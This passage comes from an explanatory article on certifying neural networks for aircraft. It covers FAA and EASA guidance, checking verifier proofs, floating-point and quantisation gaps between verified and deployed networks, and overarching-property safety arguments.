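Collins Aerospace obtained one for a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a slow conventional calculation, so it is a surrogate model like those at Airbus. Collins explained in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that it deliberately chose a modest function. A bad recommendation would mostly waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it, so the function is Level D.

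Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof among the evidence, although Cofer has led work on formal verification at Collins. This is the clearest precedent so far, but it is for testing rather than formal proof. It is also narrower than product approval, because an Issue Paper settles only what the applicant must still show.

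Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview describes airborne uses the industry is exploring but names no approved network.

The FAA has also told manufacturers which characteristics of a trained model they should expect to demonstrate. One is sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input is disturbed. A local stability proof bounds this change. Another is behaviour, including "unintended behavior", which the FAA uses to mean the output for inputs outside the operational design domain. A proof over the domain cannot cover those inputs. An engineer could run the verifier on a region outside the domain, but would first have to decide which outputs are acceptable there. It is usually easier to detect such inputs and ignore the network's output.

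### Checking the verifier's work

DO-333 requires a sound method, but a programming error can make a verifier unsound even if the mathematics behind it is correct. Most of the tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one faulty answer. The manufacturer could try to qualify the verifier, but these tools are research programs that change every year and depend on large libraries.

An alternative to qualifying a tool is to check every result independently. In its September paper, EASA states that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. This passage is about AI-based tools, but DO-330 applies the same logic to tools in general.

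A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. To make a proof as easy to check, the verifier has to record the steps behind it. A solver based on linear inequalities can do this compactly using Farkas' lemma. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, so the solver can record the weights as the proof.

Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 1, and the property that y is at most 1.5. A violation would need y > 1.5. The verifier splits on the sign of x:

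if x ≥ 0: y = x and x ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5

if x ≤ 0: y = −x and −x ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5

In each case the contradiction comes from adding the constraints with weights of 1. The checker repeats the additions and confirms that the two cases cover every x. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the weights, so the checker can be a short program, which is much easier to qualify.

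Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced a valid proof in almost all cases, and they judged the extra time minimal. The proofs can still be very large, because each case the solver rules out needs its own set of weights, with up to one weight per inequality, and a hard query may have a huge number of cases. The overhead measured on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each, is therefore weak evidence about a vision network with a million neurons.

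The checker has to be trustworthy too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) wrote one in Imandra, a system in which a programmer can calculate with exact numbers and prove theorems about the program. No checker can detect that an engineer wrote the wrong property or loaded the wrong network, because the proof would still be valid for that property and network.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

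A perfect proof about real numbers may still be false on an aircraft. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change a result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1 regardless of the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding the 1 first gives 0 because the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, while subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add the same terms in different orders, and a verifier that uses real-number arithmetic does not exactly model either computation.

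Jia and Rinard turned this into an attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). Using trained image classifiers and a complete verifier, they looked for images that the verifier could only just declare robust. They then found disturbed versions of these images, near the edge of the permitted region, that the real program misclassified, although the verifier had ruled this out. In the same year, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed a network with a hidden switch that depends on lost digits, much like the 1 in the example. They reported in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that the verifier did not detect the switch and declared the network robust.

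The first attack works on honestly trained networks, but only where the property holds with almost no margin, so an engineer can defend against it by proving a slightly stricter property. The second attack requires somebody to choose the weights maliciously, so it matters mainly to a manufacturer that buys networks from a supplier.

The required margin depends on the network. Each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a neuron that adds n products, none larger than 1, a standard worst-case bound on the total error is roughly

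n × n × 6 × 10⁻⁸

For the 50 inputs to a hidden neuron in ACAS Xu, this worst-case error is 0.00015, and for 1,000 inputs it is 0.06. The errors then pass through later layers, which may enlarge them. Actual errors are usually far smaller because many of them cancel, but a proof cannot rely on that. Leaving a margin for the worst case would be easy for a small network with a clear-cut property.

### The network on the aircraft

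Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one. The conversion may merge layers or replace 32-bit weights with 8-bit whole numbers. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so replacing the weights can change the network far more than floating-point rounding does. A proof about the trained network then applies to a different function from the one that runs on the aircraft.

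Conventional software has a similar gap between source code and the compiled program. Under DO-333, engineers who prove a property of the source code must either show that it still holds after compilation or test the compiled program. EASA's objective on converting the model requires comparable evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft of ED-324 calls for checking the implemented model against the trained one at the level of the whole system, because checking any single piece of hardware or software cannot show that they match.

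The FAA has criticised the draft for focusing on the development process instead of the deployed product. This objection could favour formal verification, since a proof applies to one fixed set of weights, however they were trained. But the manufacturer would have to verify the network after it has been converted for deployment, with its final weights and number format. Researchers have built verifiers for networks with whole-number weights, though none of the manufacturers' studies reports a proof about code running on flight hardware.

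An engineer can still use a proof about the original network if the conversion error has a guaranteed limit. Suppose the original network's predicted bearing life is proven to stay below 130 hours over some region of inputs, and the converted network's prediction never differs from it by more than 2 hours in that region. The converted network's prediction then stays below 132 hours. Engineers can estimate the 2-hour limit by testing, but they need a second proof, covering both networks together, to guarantee it.

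### Evidence that answers other questions

Applicants have limited time and money to divide among formal verification, statistical testing, run-time monitors and safety arguments. These support different claims, so they are poor substitutes for one another.

A proof that brightness changes cannot move the network's estimate of a runway corner covers every change in the stated range, including those nobody would have thought to test. It does not give a failure rate, which applicants may need for the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The random sampling that Levy and Perl propose gives a rate, but only for an assumed mix of conditions. A run-time monitor limits the harm when the network is wrong, including in conditions that neither the proof nor the samples covered, but it does not reduce how often that happens.

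Researchers from industry, NASA and the FAA developed the overarching properties as an alternative to long lists of objectives, in an attempt to judge an applicant's case as a whole. The applicant argues that a system has three properties. Intent means that the written description of the system's behaviour matches what people need. Correctness means that the system does what the description requires under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

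Formal verification mostly supports correctness. Intent needs separate evidence because the property itself may be wrong, like the ACAS Xu property that turned out to be too strict. A property that is too weak is worse, because it can be proved without any sign of the mistake. Innocuity is difficult to show for a network because its unwanted behaviour uses the same weights as the behaviour the applicant wants. No part of the network is clearly surplus to the requirements, whereas code that serves no requirement can be deleted from a conventional program.

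The FAA has sponsored research on this approach for several years. The FAA's *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) develops it for machine learning and carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies it to an AI-assisted system at Level A, a level the European drafts do not cover. The system was invented to try out the argument, so applicants can use the study as a pattern but not as a precedent.

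In an argument of this kind, the applicant also has to state which claim the proof supports and what else must be true for the claim to hold: that the input region contains the real inputs, that the verifier or its checker is sound, and that the converted network behaves like the verified one. An assessor can then challenge each assumption separately, which a competition score or a count of verified images does not allow.
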